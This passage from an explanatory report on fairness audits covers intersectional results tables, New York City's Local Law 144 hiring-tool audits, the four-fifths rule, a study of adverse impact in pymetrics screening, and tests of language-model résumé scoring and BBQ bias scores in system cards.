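| People who stutter | Unknown | – | – | – | Not assessed: not recorded |

A group passes if its whole interval is below 12% and fails if its whole interval is above 12%. The software fails overall because it fails for Korean callers, even though the average for all callers is well within the limit. With a Bonferroni correction for the seven measured groups, it would still fail for Korean callers, but the result for callers who gave no ethnicity would change to "unresolved".

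The coarse rows help readers interpret the fine ones. The 14 Korean women over 60 are too few for a verdict on their own, but the row for all Korean callers gives a strong reason to test more women in this group. The row for Asian callers shows how much a broader category would have concealed.

Any summary score belongs beside this table, with a note of how the auditor calculated it and when they chose it. WHO similarly recommends that analysts of health statistics inspect each group's results and calculate several summary measures. Wang and colleagues accept that full tables are unwieldy while developers are still adjusting a model, but want a full table before deployment.

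If publishing a small group's result would expose someone, the auditor can keep the row and mark the figures as withheld. Each group the auditor could not test also needs a row that gives the reason. Without the last two rows of the helpline table, a city official could reasonably assume that somebody had checked the software on people who stutter.

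## Judging an audit by its detail: hiring tools and language models

Most people who depend on a fairness audit see only a published summary. A job applicant, a regulator or an employer buying software has to work out from that summary which groups the auditor compared and what the comparison could have missed. New York City's hiring law has required such summaries from employers since 2023.

### The groups New York City requires

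Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website. The law covers tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation, but the city's rule limits it to cases where employers rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions. An employer who treats the score as one of several equally weighted factors doesn't need an audit.

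The auditor has to compare candidates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories make 14 intersectional groups. An auditor who does this can't repeat the trial court's mistake in the General Motors case, because the audit counts Black women as a separate group.

The base metric is the selection rate, and the auditor turns it into an impact ratio:

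impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group.

The city illustrates this with an example of 2,571 applicants. Six of the 14 intersectional groups are enough to show how it works.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 0.997 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.877 |
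| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

In the single-axis tables for the same example, the ratio is 0.98 for women and 0.95 for Asian applicants. Neither figure suggests that the tool selects Asian women noticeably less often than Asian men.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap among the highest scorers. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the top 5% and all of them are men.

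Neither the law nor the rule sets a minimum ratio for a tool. An employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although rejected candidates can sue under discrimination law.

### Small groups, missing people and omitted axes

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, along with the auditor's reason. In the city's example, Native American women are the only group with a ratio below 0.8, a common warning level. They make up 0.7% of applicants, so an auditor could leave out their ratio. A reader could still calculate it by dividing their selection rate of 41.2% by 52.2%. The ratio is very uncertain, though, because selecting one more of these women would have raised it to 0.90.

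A percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small, because noise depends on the number of people. In another of the city's examples, a group of four makes up 2.4% of the 168 applicants, so the auditor has to report its ratio. In a file of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900, even though that is enough people for a precise estimate.

Tiny groups can also distort other groups' ratios, because each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. In the example with 168 applicants, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which ties them for the highest rate at 75%. If the fourth had too, the highest rate would be 100%, and the ratio for white men would fall from 0.47 to 0.35 even though their own results had not changed.

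A reader should check that the fine groups add up to the coarse ones. In the city's larger example, the table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, but the table by race and sex lists only 395, with 172 selected. The ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.97 using the first table and 0.84 using the second. The example is only an illustration, but a real summary with such a discrepancy would need an explanation.

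The summary must also include the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, but it doesn't have to include how often the tool selected them. The larger example has 250 such people, more than the number of Black women. If the tool disadvantaged this unknown group, the published tables wouldn't show it.

The law does not require results by age, disability, first language or sexual orientation. An employer could comply without learning that its tool rejects most people over 60. The law also does not split broad categories, so a Korean woman over 60 counts only as an Asian woman.

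The racial categories come from EEO-1, a form on which companies with at least 100 employees report the demographics of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). In July, EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the form. The city's rule defines its groups by reference to EEO-1, so the city may have to write its own list, and it could then add axes or finer categories.

### What reviewers found about compliance

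Few employers seem to have published audits. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites 2024 research that found only 5% of covered employers had posted one, and that 96% of the posted audits reported passing ratios. The 96% figure is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, since an employer with a bad result has a reason not to post it. A missing audit is also hard to interpret, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

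The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement for the two years to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible.

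The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but it would not add any of the demographic axes the audits leave out.

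### The four-fifths rule

The warning level of 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, a group's selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages the group, whether or not anyone intended it.

As Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, apply the rule, the difference must also be statistically significant. They calculate

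z = (s₁ − s₂)/√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The difference counts if z is at least 1.96 in size. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 39% of another. The ratio is 0.78, but the difference is significant only if each group has about 160 people or more. In small groups, only very large gaps count. If a tool selects 15 of 30 white applicants, it would have to select no more than 7 of 30 Black applicants.

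A ratio below 0.8 may lead to an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. The employer can argue that the tool is job-related and that the business needs it. A tool with a ratio above 0.8 may still be unfair, because selection rates don't measure how many qualified people it rejected.

The federal guidelines may not last much longer. National Law Review reports that the EEOC plans to rescind its own interpretation of them. The agency had not yet issued the rule at the time of the report, but final action was projected for November 2026, with the change taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has gone to the White House for review. New York's rule contains its own definition of the impact ratio, so the city's auditors would still have to calculate it.

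### Four million applications to one vendor's tools

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants using online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model then marked each applicant as "recommend" or "do not recommend".

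The records cover December 2018 to December 2022 and include 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the tools easily pass the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 80%. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled results.

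But nobody applies to all 1,746 positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, illustrates the problem with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the results might look like this.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
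|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.63 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 (55%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 1.00 |

This is fairness gerrymandering with jobs in place of a second demographic attribute. The auditor has to examine each job separately, because breaking results down by race and sex together would not reveal the pattern if it were the same for women and men.

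Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. The positions with adverse impact attracted a disproportionate share of applications.

| | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one |
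|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.6% | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Asian | 5.3% | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Hispanic | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Black women | 8.5% | 43.8% | 50.8% |
| Black men | 9.7% | 35.4% | 40.7% |
| Asian women | 6.7% | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Asian men | 5.2% | 19.5% | 24.6% |

If the tools had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most recommended racial group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

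The last two columns are easy to confuse. In the paper, 26% and 15% are shares of applications from Black and Asian applicants, but Stanford HAI's summary gives them as shares of the applicants themselves. The shares of applicants are higher, 31% and 19%, because some people applied for several jobs.

About half of Black women applied to a position with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 31% for Black applicants as a whole. The tools selected Black women and Black men at nearly the same overall rates, 53.0% and 52.0%, and Bommasani and colleagues describe the racial disparities as similar for both sexes. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the tools treated Black women much worse than Black men. Part of the increase probably comes from the four-fifths rule itself, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. Dividing applicants into finer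 groups can raise that highest rate but never lower it, so a group can fail the rule more often even if its own selection rate stays the same.

### How far the hiring study reaches

About 60% of applicants gave no race. The researchers did not try to infer it, and they tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They could therefore test only 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants, fewer than half of the total. They expect they undercounted the people affected. The percentages of positions could be too high or too low, since nobody knows how the untested positions compare.

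They also used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to correct for testing so many positions. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 10.6% to 17.6%. Some of the extra positions could be due to chance, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figures may matter to a regulator deciding which employers to investigate.

The study can't show whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, whether a fairer test was available, or whether any employer broke the law. Its data come from one vendor that used games, so tools that screen résumés may behave differently. Still, there was adverse impact in particular positions even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model and its games had no obvious connection with race.

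### The unit of decision is also a level of detail

An auditor can pool decisions by vendor, employer, occupation or job, just as they can group people by race alone or by race and sex. In the pymetrics data, sorting positions into broad occupations did not reveal most of the adverse impact. For management jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, which passes, but 5 of the 34 positions tested had adverse impact against Black applicants.

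Local Law 144 leaves open whether an audit combines different jobs or measures each one separately. Its rule allows a vendor to combine data from many employers, and the city's larger example does so without separating the jobs. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the city's guidance for ignoring the difference and recommend measuring adverse impact for each position.

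As with demographic groups, finer detail means smaller samples. The positions in the study received an average of 2,404 applications, but a small company might get 40. That company could report its own result, with a margin of error, beside the vendor's result for similar jobs. The vendor's overall average is of little use to someone turned down for one particular job.

Auditing each stage of hiring separately can also miss a disparity. Suppose an employer uses a résumé filter, a test and an interview, and at each stage one group passes at 90% of the rate of another. Every stage meets the four-fifths rule, but across all three the ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, below the rule's 0.8 threshold. *Applied and Filtered* uses five years of decisions to audit the whole process at Barcelona's public employment service, not only the automated step. Its fairness results changed over time, so an audit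 of a single year could have been misleading.

Of the people who applied for four positions through pymetrics, 10% were not recommended for any of them, more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the decisions were independent. Finding this pattern requires following each applicant across jobs, because neither separate audits of each job nor results by demographic group would show that the same people kept failing.

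### Testing language models with invented applicants

A language model can also score résumés, and an auditor can test it by changing the names on otherwise identical ones. Because the applicants are invented, Article 4a and the other limits on sensitive data hardly matter, and the auditor can make as many résumés as needed for each group. Economists have long tested employers this way. In one study that Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed, researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies.

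*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The models scored about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names suggesting Black or white women or men. They gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but most gave Black men lower scores, a pattern that a comparison by race alone could hide. At a fixed cutoff, the differences could change a candidate's chance of selection by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

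Small score differences can have this effect because many candidates are close to the cutoff. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the employer interviews the top half. A candidate who loses half a point because of a name is about 2 percentage points less likely to get an interview. This gap would pass the four-fifths rule, since a selection rate of 48% is 96% of a rate of 50%.

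In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The models favoured white-sounding names in 85.1% of comparisons and women's names in only 11.1%. Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of comparisons. This study and the earlier one both found a disadvantage for Black men, but their results for women differ.

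The wording of the task can matter as much as the model. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that telling models not to discriminate stopped working once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company. The models then favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these three studies, so the results are a poor guide to current products. An employer should test the version it uses, with its own instructions and job descriptions.

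### What a name signals

A name can suggest age, religion, social class or where someone's parents were born, as well as race and sex. If a model scores Jamal lower than Greg, the cause may be race, assumptions about class, or how often each name appeared in the training data. Wilson and Caliskan found that the frequency of a name affected their results.

An auditor therefore needs many names for each group, not just many résumés. Suppose the average scores of names within a group have a standard deviation of 2 points. With five names per group, the standard error of the group's average is at least 2/√5 ≈ 0.9 points, even if the auditor tests a million résumés. With 100 names, it could fall to 0.2 points. A report that gives only the number of résumés can make its results look far more precise than they are.

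Names are less useful for signalling finer groups, since many groups share surnames such as Lee and few names indicate that someone is over 60. The auditor can add other clues, such as a graduation date or membership of a Korean students' association, but each clue may change the score for reasons other than demographics. For example, an earlier graduation date also suggests more experience. One solution is to give the comparison group a matching clue, such as membership of another students' association.

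The auditor could instead state the candidate's identity outright. This makes the group clear, but few real applicants write "I am a Korean woman" on a résumé, and a model may respond differently to an explicit statement than to a name. A sound audit includes both methods, with separate results for each.

These tests also can't show whether a model undervalues the schools, jobs or ways of writing that are more common in one group, because they give every group the same qualifications. To measure that, an auditor needs real résumés with demographic labels, which raises the same privacy problems as before.

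### Bias scores in system cards

An employer that buys access to a general language model may look for evidence of fairness in the model's system card, where the developer describes the model's tests and risks. The 2025 cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both used BBQ, a set of questions that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022.

A BBQ question describes two people from different groups and asks, for example, which of them was bad with technology. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is that nobody can tell. The other version adds enough information to answer, and the correct answer may go against the stereotype. The questions cover nine axes, including age, disability, race, religion and sexual orientation. They also cover two combinations, race with gender and race with social class.

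The test is therefore more detailed than Local Law 144, but the published results were less detailed than the test because both cards gave overall figures for each model instead of results for each group. A reader can't tell whether a model has a slight bias across all groups or a large one in a single group.

BBQ also tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions, which is different from scoring a job applicant. A good result offers some reassurance about a chatbot, but it wouldn't rule out the kind of gaps found in the résumé experiments. Developers already have the results for each set of questions, and the people in them are invented, so publishing the full table would take little work and wouldn't put anyone's privacy at risk.

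### Questions to ask about any audit

A full results table, like the helpline example in the previous section, answers many questions in advance. Most published audits are shorter, and a reader may have to ask the auditor:

- Do the results cover the product version, job and stage of the decision that I care about, or an average over many?
- Which axes did you cross, which categories did you split, and which harms could your groups not reveal?
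- Did people report their own group, did someone infer it, or did you invent the people and signal it with names?
- How many people had no label, and how did the system treat them?
- Which groups did you leave out or merge, and would their results have changed the verdict?
- Does each percentage count people, applications, recordings or jobs, and do the fine groups add up to the coarse ones?
- What result would have counted as a failure, and did you decide that before you saw the data?
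- What has changed since the test, and who will run it again?
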